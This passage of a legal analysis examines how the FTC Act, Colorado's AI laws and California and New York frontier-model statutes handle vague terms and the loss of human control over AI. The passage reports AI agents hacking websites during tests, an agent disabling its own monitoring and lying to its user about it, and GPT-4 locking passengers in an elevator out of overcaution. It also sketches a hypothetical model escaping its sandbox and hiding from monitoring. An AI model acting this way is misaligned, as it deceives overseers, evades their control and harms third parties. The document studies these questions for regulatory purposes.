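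Moriarty also sees a problem for the new statement in the FTC's 1984 tractor decision, where the agency refused to treat mere silence about a danger as deception because almost any omission could then qualify. The FTC now infers a promise from general advertising and treats silence about the model's aims as breaking that promise. The agency does not have to prove an injury if it relies on deception. Sayyed thinks an unfairness theory would be hard to sustain, because receiving an answer one finds politically distasteful is close to the emotional harm that the 1980 letter excluded.

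The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. The proposal binds nobody, but it was already shaping legal advice, as the data security settlements had. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* advises clients to check whether their public claims about accuracy match what they train their models to do.

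The theory could apply more broadly than its drafters may have intended. Moriarty suggests that users might also expect an AI system to keep their data secure, or to recommend products without favouring paying advertisers. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises an agent as under the customer's control could be deceiving customers if they cannot stop it. But the company could cure the deception by disclosing that nobody can stop the agent, without giving customers any more control.

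### The chairman and the agents

Ferguson had been cautious about applying the FTC Act to AI, both in Rytr and when he opposed sending a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department. He said the complaint misread the statute and conflicted with free speech. During 2026, however, several unreleased AI models hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively while companies were testing them, and both the administration and Ferguson changed their tone.

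At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson said it was too early for new laws and that regulators should first find out whether existing consumer protection and product liability law was enough. He also criticized people who talk about agents as if they were independent actors, saying this helps companies avoid responsibility. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

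That is sensible when a person gives an instruction and the agent carries it out. It is less helpful when an agent told to solve a test problem breaks into a stranger's computer along the way, since nobody told it to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised a related difficulty at a Senate hearing the following week. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and it is hard to say who intended the break-in. The unfairness test avoids this problem because it depends on what the company's practice did to consumers and whether the benefits were worth it, not on intent.

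Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a national standard in practice, requiring companies to keep permanent records of who authorized each task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. That is a large conclusion to draw from a conference remark, which carries less weight than even a formal policy statement. Still, a company can check whether it has such records, and a developer would be unwise to meet the FTC without them.

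On September 30 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before the best-known incident, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The news came a day after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to enforce commitments of this kind. It could do so by treating a broken public promise as deception, as it did with GeoCities' privacy policy, but only if the promise is specific enough to show when a company has broken it.

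The FTC sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, describes demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the demands and declined further comment. The FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint or a settlement since.

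The investigation also shows what *Slaughter* means in practice. Curi reports that Ferguson co-chairs the President's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that said in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. His dual role may speed up the government's response, but companies, and perhaps judges, will find it harder to tell whether the FTC is reading its statute or carrying out the President's current policy.

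### The unfairness test applied to a break-in

Suppose a developer tests how well an unreleased agent can find security flaws and leaves the test machines connected to the internet. The agent gets out of the test environment, breaks into a website that stores personal data on 200,000 people, and copies the data to a public server. Replacing cards, changing passwords and dealing with fraud costs those people an average of $30 each, or $6 million in total.

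The injury is **substantial**. The people injured were the website's customers, not the developer's, but the FTC has brought unfairness cases before on behalf of people who weren't the defendant's customers. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against Accusearch, a company that sold people's private telephone records to strangers.

Nor could the 200,000 people have avoided the injury, since they did not know that the test was happening.

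The remaining question is whether the benefits outweighed the harm, and the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Wyndham* shows how to compare them. Finding security flaws may protect everyone, as the developer will argue, but the practice at issue is testing with an open connection, so only the extra benefit of leaving it open counts. Suppose the chance of a break-in was 5 percent with the connection and 0.5 percent without it. Disconnecting the machines would then have cut the expected loss from $300,000 to $30,000. If doing so would have cost the developer $40,000 in delays, the practice fails the test, because the developer saved $40,000 by exposing strangers to $270,000 in extra expected losses.

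Ferguson's dissent in Rytr would not protect this developer. He objected to blaming a company for what its customers might do with a general tool, but this developer ran the agent itself. His demand for proof of injury would matter more if the agent had entered the website and taken nothing. The FTC could still sue, because the statute covers practices likely to cause injury, but LabMD's case shows how hard likely injury can be to prove.

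Whether a developer had notice would depend partly on when the incident happened. The developer in the first such incident could argue that nobody expected an agent to behave this way. A developer that left the connection open after similar break-ins had been in the news would be in Wyndham's position after its second breach. The FTC's order would also have to be specific. After *LabMD*, a court would probably reject an order to test agents "safely" but could uphold one to run hacking tests only on disconnected machines. Because of *AMG*, the 200,000 people might never recover their $6 million through the FTC's case.

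### Where the test stops

The same law is much less useful against the gradual loss of control over decisions. The FTC could not sue the bank with the loan-ranking system, because the FTC Act exempts banks, though other regulators can enforce similar bans against them. The FTC would have authority over a mortgage company that is not a bank. The Act also covers only business, so it would not reach a state office that let AI decide who gets welfare benefits.

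Suppose such a company handles 50,000 applications a year. Its AI system saves each applicant $100 in fees, or $5 million in total. It also wrongly refuses 400 people, who each spend $1,500 on getting a loan elsewhere, for a total injury of $600,000. The practice easily passes the test. Nobody left at the company can overrule the system, but the benefits are more than eight times the injury, and some of the refused applicants could have gone first to a competitor whose staff still review applications by hand.

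Suppose every competing lender also gives up its human reviewers, one after another. A refused applicant eventually has nowhere else to go, and if the lenders' systems share a fault, no lender has the people to find and correct it. The last lender to give up its reviewers makes the injury unavoidable, although it only does what the others have already done. The FTC would have to sue one lender for a harm that all of them caused.

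Some of the loss would fall on voters and regulators rather than borrowers. They might want lenders to change how they judge applicants and discover that nobody in the industry knew how. This could matter a great deal, but it is not a measurable injury to particular consumers, and the 1980 letter ruled out speculative harm. The FTC also could not rely mainly on a national policy of keeping people in charge of important decisions, because Congress does not allow public policy to be a primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

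### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general now fill in these words alongside the FTC. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi reports.

Many state laws borrow their main terms from the FTC Act, so state judges will be deciding how nearly the same language applies to chatbots. Some states still use the FTC's 1964 criteria, which include whether a practice is immoral or oppressive and may cover conduct that the federal test does not. The President cannot remove a state attorney general, so state cases can continue if the FTC changes course again after an election.

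This gradual elaboration is happening in more than one state at once, which creates difficulties for the companies. A ruling in one state does not bind judges in another, so OpenAI could win in one and lose in the other on the same facts, much as grocers did under the Lever Act before the Supreme Court ruled. The suits also concern what a company told the users of its product, so a state that wants companies to keep people able to overrule AI systems would probably have to pass a law requiring it.

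## 2024 to 2026: states try broad duties for AI

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which centered on a duty of "reasonable care". The legislature replaced that duty two years later, before any court had ruled on it. California and New York passed narrower laws for developers of the most powerful models, and both laws mention an AI system escaping its developer's control.

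### Reasonable care in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of high-risk AI systems, and the businesses that use them ("deployers"), to use reasonable care to protect people from "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, an important decision about someone's job, loan, housing, schooling, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services.

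A deployer had to run a risk management program, assess each system every year and let people appeal decisions that went against them. If it did all this and followed any rules the attorney general made, courts would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

The attorney general could therefore define much of the duty through rules on the risk programs, the yearly assessments and what a company had to do to earn the presumption. Such rules would have given companies a published list of steps to follow, which is more than the FTC gave Wyndham. But the Act did not require him to make rules, and he had adopted no final ones by April 2026. Only he could enforce the Act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

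### xAI's three terms

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser on April 9, 2026. Much of its complaint was about free speech, but it also argued that the Act was void for vagueness. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, from the legal news service Mealey's, quotes three terms that xAI thought the Act did not adequately define. xAI added that giving one official sole power to enforce such terms "invites arbitrary enforcement".

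The first term was "high-risk artificial intelligence system". In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that "high-risk" imposed "no meaningful limitation", because "any use" of a system's output as a basis for a decision made the system a substantial factor. This is an objection to the law's breadth, and a broad law can still be clear. xAI also had to show that the Act applied to it. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that xAI called Grok high-risk because recruiters use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers use it to speed up underwriting. If the law plainly covered Grok, xAI's vagueness claim was weaker under *Hoffman Estates*. xAI's terms of service forbid using the consumer chatbot for "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, education, employment, housing and insurance, a list close to Colorado's.

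The word "unlawful" tied the definition of "algorithmic discrimination" to existing discrimination law, so companies had more to go on than they did with "materially detrimental" in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. But courts usually apply discrimination law to one employer or landlord after the event, while a developer had to anticipate discrimination before it happened. Suppose a hiring model recommends 30 percent of the men who apply and 24 percent of the women. Whether that gap is unlawful can depend on the job, the employer's reasons and whether another method would have worked as well. A developer that sells the model to 500 employers knows few of those facts.

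The third term, "historical discrimination", appeared only in an exception for AI used solely to widen a company's pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Act did not define which discrimination counted or how long ago it had to have happened. But a company that was unsure could choose not to rely on the exception, and EPIC made the same point about "best interests" in California. xAI's more serious objection was that the exception favoured one view of fairness, which is a different constitutional claim.

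The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, under a civil rights statute that lets it join equal protection cases of general public importance. It argued that Colorado was pressing companies into "demographic-conscious use of AI", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The Justice Department (2026), when it announced the move, objected to laws that make AI models "produce false results". Both arguments would apply to a precisely worded law as much as to a vague one.

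### An order without a ruling

Three days later, federal magistrate judge Cyrus Chung halted enforcement at the joint request of the parties. His two-page *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) gives practical reasons, such as sparing the parties the cost of litigation, and does not discuss vagueness or any of xAI's other claims. The court's docket, as the Clearinghouse recorded it in mid-November 2026, shows no later ruling on those claims.

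The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs before the judge rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

### What replaced the duty

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed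 and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old duty was due to begin on June 30, 2026, so it arguably applied for the six months in between, but Chung's order prevented the attorney general from enforcing it.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), companies have a set of more specific duties:

- Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data trained it and what its known limitations are.
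- Deployers must tell people that they use automated technology in an important decision.
- If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played.
- That person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

Legislators also required developers to predict less. The 2024 Act made them describe "reasonably foreseeable" uses and risks, while the new law requires only intended uses and known risks. Until 2030, an attorney general who thinks a violation can be fixed must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

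The new law still leaves some terms open to interpretation. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The attorney general may clarify this phrase with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". He must also adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027. He filed draft rules in August and invited comments until at least October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Colorado is therefore trying to clarify some of the law before anyone faces a penalty.

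The right to "meaningful human review" bears directly on the erosion of human control. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, look at the underlying evidence and "not default to the system output". A bank whose last capable loan officer had retired could not offer such a review, so the law gives it a reason to keep somebody who can. A bank can also check in advance whether it meets most of these conditions.

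The protection has two gaps. First, it helps only people who are turned down and ask for a review, so nobody has to look at the loans that staff approve in batches. Second, the bank owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank that had let its staff's skills fade could argue that rebuilding them would cost too much, and so benefit from the loss that the review is meant to prevent. The attorney general could close the second gap by excluding costs that a company brought on itself.

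### Unworkable, or ended too soon?

The officials responsible for the 2024 Act were among its critics. When Polis signed it, he objected that it regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent". Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive". A set of proposed amendments on the Colorado General Assembly's website included the complaint that developers had to "anticipate or predict uses" of their systems. This was partly fair, because developers had to describe foreseeable uses, although their duty of care covered only intended and contracted ones. Hardly any legislator voted to keep the duty, which those who think it was unworkable can cite as further evidence.

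The other reading is that political pressure ended the duty before anyone could learn whether it worked. Business groups warned from the start that it would stifle innovation. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Weiser and four other leading Democrats pressed the legislature into delaying it in 2025. A White House order singled out the Act that December. The legislature then passed the replacement in less than two weeks, while xAI's lawsuit was pending. But the suit cannot have started the repeal, because a working group that Polis had convened published a draft without the duty three weeks before it was filed.

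The second reading fits the record better. Most of the criticism that xAI collected in its complaint was about cost, innovation and a patchwork of state laws, and little of it was about companies being unable to tell what reasonable care meant. Colorado's duty may still have been unworkable, but no judge ever tried to apply it, so there is no evidence of the kind the Supreme Court had in *L. Cohen Grocery* and *Johnson*, where it could point to judges who had tried to apply the words and had disagreed.

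A new duty is easiest to attack before its first cases, when opponents can interpret its words in the worst plausible way. Colorado allowed almost 21 months between signing the Act and its original start date, and later added five more, but the attorney general adopted no rules in that time. A legislature that wants to protect a broad duty could require the first rules well before the duty begins. Even after the repeal, the FTC objects to Colorado's law in its proposed statement on state AI laws, as the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) indicates.

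### Escaping control in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. They must also assess the risk of a model they use internally "circumventing oversight mechanisms."

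A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, and one of these is the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Some of the wording is easy to check and some is not:

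| Wording in SB 53 | What a developer can check | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Whether staff or users could still stop the model | What counts as control, and how long a lapse must last |
| "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Whether anyone was hurt | When control is lost, and whether that caused the injury |
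| "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | What the model did, if the company kept good logs | Whether the episode shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law also requires |

Suppose an unreleased model escapes its test environment, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a week. Nobody is hurt, so the clause on loss of control does not apply. If the model hid its activity from the company's monitoring, the company may have to report the incident under the clause on deception, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If the model hid nothing and left through a connection someone forgot to close, the company may not have to report the incident.

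The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the episode was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That could have included the escape through the open connection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's definitions, including the words about evading control, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less than California allows.

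The two states differ more in who can refine the terms. California's Department of Technology recommends yearly updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them. No state agency there has express power to define "control". The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, so courts and settlements will probably determine what the word means. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and those rules could clarify the word sooner.

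Fair notice is less of a problem for these laws than for Colorado's duty, because neither forbids losing control of a model. A company that is unsure whether an incident counts can report it anyway. It is harder to judge whether the duty to follow a published plan gives fair notice. Freeman found California's similar rule for children's services vague because the companies' own policies were loose. A developer that writes a precise plan, however, gives the state more ways to catch violations.

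Both laws also leave out gradual loss of control. They cover a single incident that causes many casualties or enormous damage, and a model that escapes the control of the people in charge of it. The bank's loan-ranking system never escapes the staff's control, because they willingly hand over their decisions to it, a few at a time.

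## 2025 to 2026: AI systems as readers of broad rules

Companies increasingly let AI agents act without a person approving each step, so the models behind those agents will sometimes have to apply a law's terms themselves. Researchers have begun to test how consistently models can do this. Most tests use rules companies write for their own models, but those rules are often as broad as a statute. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models partly on a written "constitution". In the original method, a model criticized and revised its own answers using principles such as preferring whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

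In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show how such a rule can go wrong. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator, under a rule that a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. It kept the doors shut even after later prompts added that 16 hours had passed and that one passenger was crying.

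### How far models disagree

He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules. They then asked five open models of moderate size to judge, yes or no, whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations with people complied with each rule. They tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and five of the most disputed rules on 5,000.

They measured disagreement by entropy. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes, a conversation's score is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The score is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

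For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The third most disputed rule required the chatbot to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control". Its average score was 0.64, so at least one model dissented in roughly two-thirds or more of the conversations.

The figure probably overstates the problem for a law on human control. Most people who talk to a chatbot want help with something like a recipe or an essay, and a recipe has nothing to do with who should control AI. The models may often have differed on whether the rule applied at all.

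### Two remedies borrowed from law

Judges limit their own discretion with canons, which are general maxims for reading legal texts. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on canons and broader theories of interpretation, and gave all five models the same one each time. For the human-control rule, the most helpful instruction was to treat anything the rule did not list as deliberately left out. It cut the average score from 0.64 to 0.43. Telling the models to follow the rule's purpose made almost no difference. For a rule requiring "caution and conservative judgment", the most helpful instruction was to read the parts of the rule as compatible.

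A legislature can't pick one canon of interpretation and expect it to settle every term. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Hart's explanation that canons can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are general rules that need interpreting too.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as an agency does when it clarifies a statute. The researchers chose the five rules on which the 12 instructions had produced the most disagreement. One model proposed new wording, and another applied each version under all 12 instructions.

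| Original rule | Revised rule | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Respect" privacy, property and similar rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce" global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
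| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce" those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something, which probably explains much of their gain. A recipe, for example, does not oppose torture but clearly complies with a rule against promoting it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions found no substantial change in meaning. A court might find one, because a duty to protect something usually demands more than a duty not to harm it.

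Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a rule still serves its purpose, because models can agree on how to apply a requirement that doesn't serve it. One version of the last rule, which the researchers did not select, required every reply to include an original "song or rhyme" that teaches good behaviour, and a model can check for a rhyme very reliably.

The researchers tested the rewritten rules on a single model, so the gains might not carry over to models from other companies. Testing one model also may not reveal disagreement among several. A rule on equality and discrimination, for example, produced the most disagreement among the five models, at 0.81, but almost none when a single model applied it under different canons.

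### Can a model apply "reasonable"?

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that words such as "reasonable" and "fair" are especially hard for language models. Legislators use these words to give judges discretion, and judges exercise it using knowledge of social norms, ethics and common sense. Nobody has fully written this knowledge down, so a better search tool cannot supply all of it. Linna and Linna also argue that splitting the work among several AI agents does not help, because open-textured terms do not break down into well-defined factors. Precedent is also difficult because judges look for earlier cases that are similar in legally relevant ways, while common retrieval tools find cases with similar language.

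They did not test any systems, and the history of "unfair" counts against part of their argument. After decades of cases, the FTC's commissioners broke the word down into substantial injury, avoidability and benefits. Each part still takes judgment, but they give a model something more definite to work on than the word alone. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds that software could check whether a legal argument covers every required factor, although the argument might cover them all and still weigh them badly.

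Newer models also agree much more often when someone has filled in the detail. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested six models on labels such as harassment and non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in about 24 of every 1,000 conversations when given a short definition of harassment, and in one per 1,000 when given a rulebook of more than 300 lines. Across all the comparisons, the rulebooks reduced disagreement by a factor of up to 57.

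Models also agreed with one another more often than people did. On a separate set of test conversations about non-violent crime, three leading models disagreed in 84 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 301 for three human annotators using the same rulebook.

Berlin and Swanda built their rulebooks much as agencies fill in a statute. When models disagreed, the researchers traced the dispute to a gap in the text, a person decided what the rule should be, and the decision went into the next version. This is good evidence that models can follow accumulated guidance, at least in content moderation, but weaker evidence about how they would apply a bare statutory term in its first year, when no such guidance exists. Even with the full rulebooks, 191 disagreements remained among the three leading models. Most of those the researchers checked were ambiguous, with each model relying on a different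 provision of the same document.

Tests of ordinary words used in law have had more mixed results. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, has used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the wording of such questions affects leading models less than small ones, and that leading models' answers partly match people's but are still sometimes implausible.

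### Testing a law before it passes

A legislature could use models to look for unclear terms before anyone faces a penalty, but it should not just ask a model how vague the bill is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found that such ratings track human disagreement poorly. For a set of policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the ratings were in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

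Their own method asks many readers whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases, then measures how often the answers conflict. They tried it on 20 university speech policies, using 20 real campus disputes and 30 people for each policy. Model-simulated readers ranked the policies in an order that correlated with the human ranking at 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulation is useful for finding problems, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace asking people.

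The same researchers found that vaguer statements did not win more support across opposing groups in four online public discussions. This casts some doubt on the idea that vague wording makes political agreement easier, though legislators may behave differently because they often need only enough votes to pass a bill.

### Designing models to follow the law

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues argue that developers should build legal rules and methods into AI systems. They think law is a better source of rules than a company's own document because, at least in a democracy, it comes from a public process and courts test it in real disputes.

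They describe three ways to do this. Developers can make a system obey the laws that would bind a person doing the same task, so that an agent writing advertisements would not make fraudulent claims. They can also teach it to use legal methods when a rule is unclear. For instance, if an agent told to "respect privacy" is asked to identify the owner of an anonymous account, it could consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction. Finally, developers can copy legal relationships such as agency, in which an employee must stay within the authority an employer has given and sometimes ask before acting.

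This last idea is the most directly relevant to human control, because an agent that stops to ask returns the decision to a person. It would not help much at the bank with the loan-ranking system, where staff would probably approve the agent's requests in batches too.

Kolt and colleagues leave several ambiguities unresolved. An agent's developer, user and servers may be in different states, and someone has to decide which state's law it follows. Many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. A system may also follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. For unclear law in general, they point to precedent and canons as "at least partial solutions", which fits what He and colleagues found.

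Too much obedience can also be a problem. Legislators often write rules expecting that nobody will enforce them perfectly, and Kolt and colleagues give the example of a car that will not break the speed limit in a medical emergency. A very cautious system applying a broad term might avoid every doubtful act, including many that the law allows.

They also warn that AI systems may eventually help write the law that governs them. If an agency let models draft its guidance and companies let other models apply it, people could gradually lose control over the meaning of a law intended to keep them in control.

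### From a ruling to compliance

Models could nevertheless speed up gradual elaboration. Adding a new ruling to a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives while it works, costs a developer much less than retraining the model. Berlin and Swanda write that people need new training whenever a rulebook changes, while a model receives the current version with every case.

Suppose a state rules that loan staff must open an applicant's file before refusing a loan. A bank with 400 loan officers might need weeks to train them, but it could update the instructions for its loan-ranking system overnight, telling it to withhold its recommendation until someone has opened the file.

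But this shortens only the last step. A better system prompt would not have brought the Google search ruling any sooner. A fast update can also spread a mistake. If the bank misreads the ruling, its system will repeat the error in every case, whereas 400 loan officers would probably not all make the same mistake. The bank also needs to keep old versions of its instructions, because a court should judge past decisions by the reading that applied when the bank made them.

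### Instructing a model is not notice to a company

Kolt and colleagues state that designing a system to comply with the law "does not absolve its developer or user of responsibility". The following point about fair notice is an inference from the vagueness cases, not a claim in their paper. Due process protects the people and companies that can lose their liberty or property. A model can lose neither, so the legal question is whether the company could tell what the law required, even if its model applied the term correctly every time.

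Accurate prediction alone does not answer that question. A model trained on arrest records under the Cincinnati ordinance against groups whose conduct was "annoying" to passersby might predict very well whom the police would arrest, perhaps because they usually arrested the same sorts of people. The ordinance would still be void, because the model would have learned the officers' habits and not a legal standard. A model could likewise predict a regulator's lawsuits accurately because the regulator mostly sued companies that the President disliked.

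A prediction can still help a company, much as a lawyer's opinion does. But the model's answer does not bind the agency, and a small business may not have access to an equally good model. A model's guess is also a poor substitute for the answers from officials that the Court valued in *Hoffman Estates*.

The prediction might even hurt the company. If managers ignored its system's warning that a practice was probably illegal, prosecutors could use the record to show that the managers had reason to know of the risk. Yet the managers could not learn from the warning what an unclear term such as California's "materially detrimental" meant.

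If AI models disagree about what a statute means, their disagreement could be useful evidence that the statute is vague, as disagreement among judges was in *L. Cohen Grocery* and *Johnson*. A panel of models could reveal such disagreement before anyone is prosecuted, though a court should also want evidence that ordinary readers disagree. Agreement among models would be weaker evidence that the statute is clear, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistaken reading.

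An agency can inform companies and instruct their models by publishing guidance that managers can understand and giving developers the same text.

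## A draft ban on eroding human control, tested against the record

Guidance on human control would need a statute behind it. The three versions below illustrate how Congress might write one. None comes from a bill, and nobody appears to have proposed a ban in these words. The nearest existing laws require human oversight instead of forbidding its loss. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats Article 14 as the Act's central provision on human oversight.

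### Three versions

Version A is a bare ban:

> No person may deploy an AI system in a manner that unreasonably erodes human control.

Version B replaces "unreasonably" with three elements modelled on the unfairness test:

> No person may deploy an AI system in a way that
> 1. causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial loss of people's power to review, reverse or stop a decision that the law assigns to people;
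> 2. leaves those affected with no practical way to restore that power; and
> 3. does not bring benefits that outweigh the loss.

The phrase "a decision that the law assigns to people" makes the ban's scope depend on other statutes. A law that tells a caseworker to decide who gets food assistance clearly assigns that decision. But state corporation law generally gives a company's board authority over its business, so an ambitious official could argue that the law assigns every corporate decision to people. A court would probably read the phrase to cover only specific decisions that a law gives to a particular kind of person, such as a caseworker or a pharmacist, but Congress would do better to write that limit into the ban.

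Version C keeps all of Version B and adds four protections:

- A company breaks the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, the facts that made up the loss.
- The agency must publish guidance, with examples, within 12 months.
- The agency must answer a company's written question within 60 days, and the company may rely on the answer.
- The government may seek a penalty only if a published rule, or a published order from a contested case, already covered the conduct. Otherwise it can only ask for an order to stop.

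Settlements do not count towards a penalty under Version C, because the companies that sign them admit nothing.

The limit on penalties ensures that a company gets a warning first, but a warning does not cure every vague law. *Vagueness as Impossibility* discusses a Chicago loitering ordinance that punished people only if they disobeyed a police order to leave, so everyone convicted had been warned. The Supreme Court still struck it down, six to three, because officers had "absolute discretion" to decide who was loitering. Only three justices would have struck it down for lack of notice alone. Version C is safer than Chicago's ordinance because the agency has to prove the three elements before a court orders anyone to stop.

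Here is how a company would probably fare in three cases if each version were a federal civil law:

| Case | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent weakens its own monitoring | Poor notice at first, fair notice once similar incidents are public (*Wyndham*) | Probably not covered (*Skilling*) | Not covered, and the agency cannot extend the ban by rule (*Loper Bright*) |
| Benefits staff approve AI decisions in seconds | No fair notice (*NetChoice v. Bonta*) | Fair notice, because the loss can be measured (*Wyndham*) | Fair notice, with penalties only after a rule (*National Dairy*) |
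| Six firms each remove one human check | No fair notice (*International Harvester*) | Fair notice for the one check the law requires; the rest not covered (*Wyndham*) | The same, unless Congress clearly authorizes a rule for all six (*West Virginia*) |

Version A might still survive a facial challenge, because a civil law on business conduct fails only if it amounts to no standard at all, and juries often decide what is unreasonable. But people need a reference point, as the sugar seller did in *L. Cohen Grocery*. Version A does not specify whether a company should compare its level of human control with last year's, a competitor's or that of an office that uses no AI.

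### An agent that switches off its alerts

OpenAI disclosed two incidents of this kind in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on October 3 turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack chats, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating so that the program would match a reference copy. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

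Under Version A, the company would be at fault for letting an agent change the tools that monitor it. OpenAI could fairly say that it had little time to learn from the first incident before it found the second. Another developer that gave its agents the same freedom after OpenAI's disclosure would have a weaker excuse, much as Wyndham did after its second breach.

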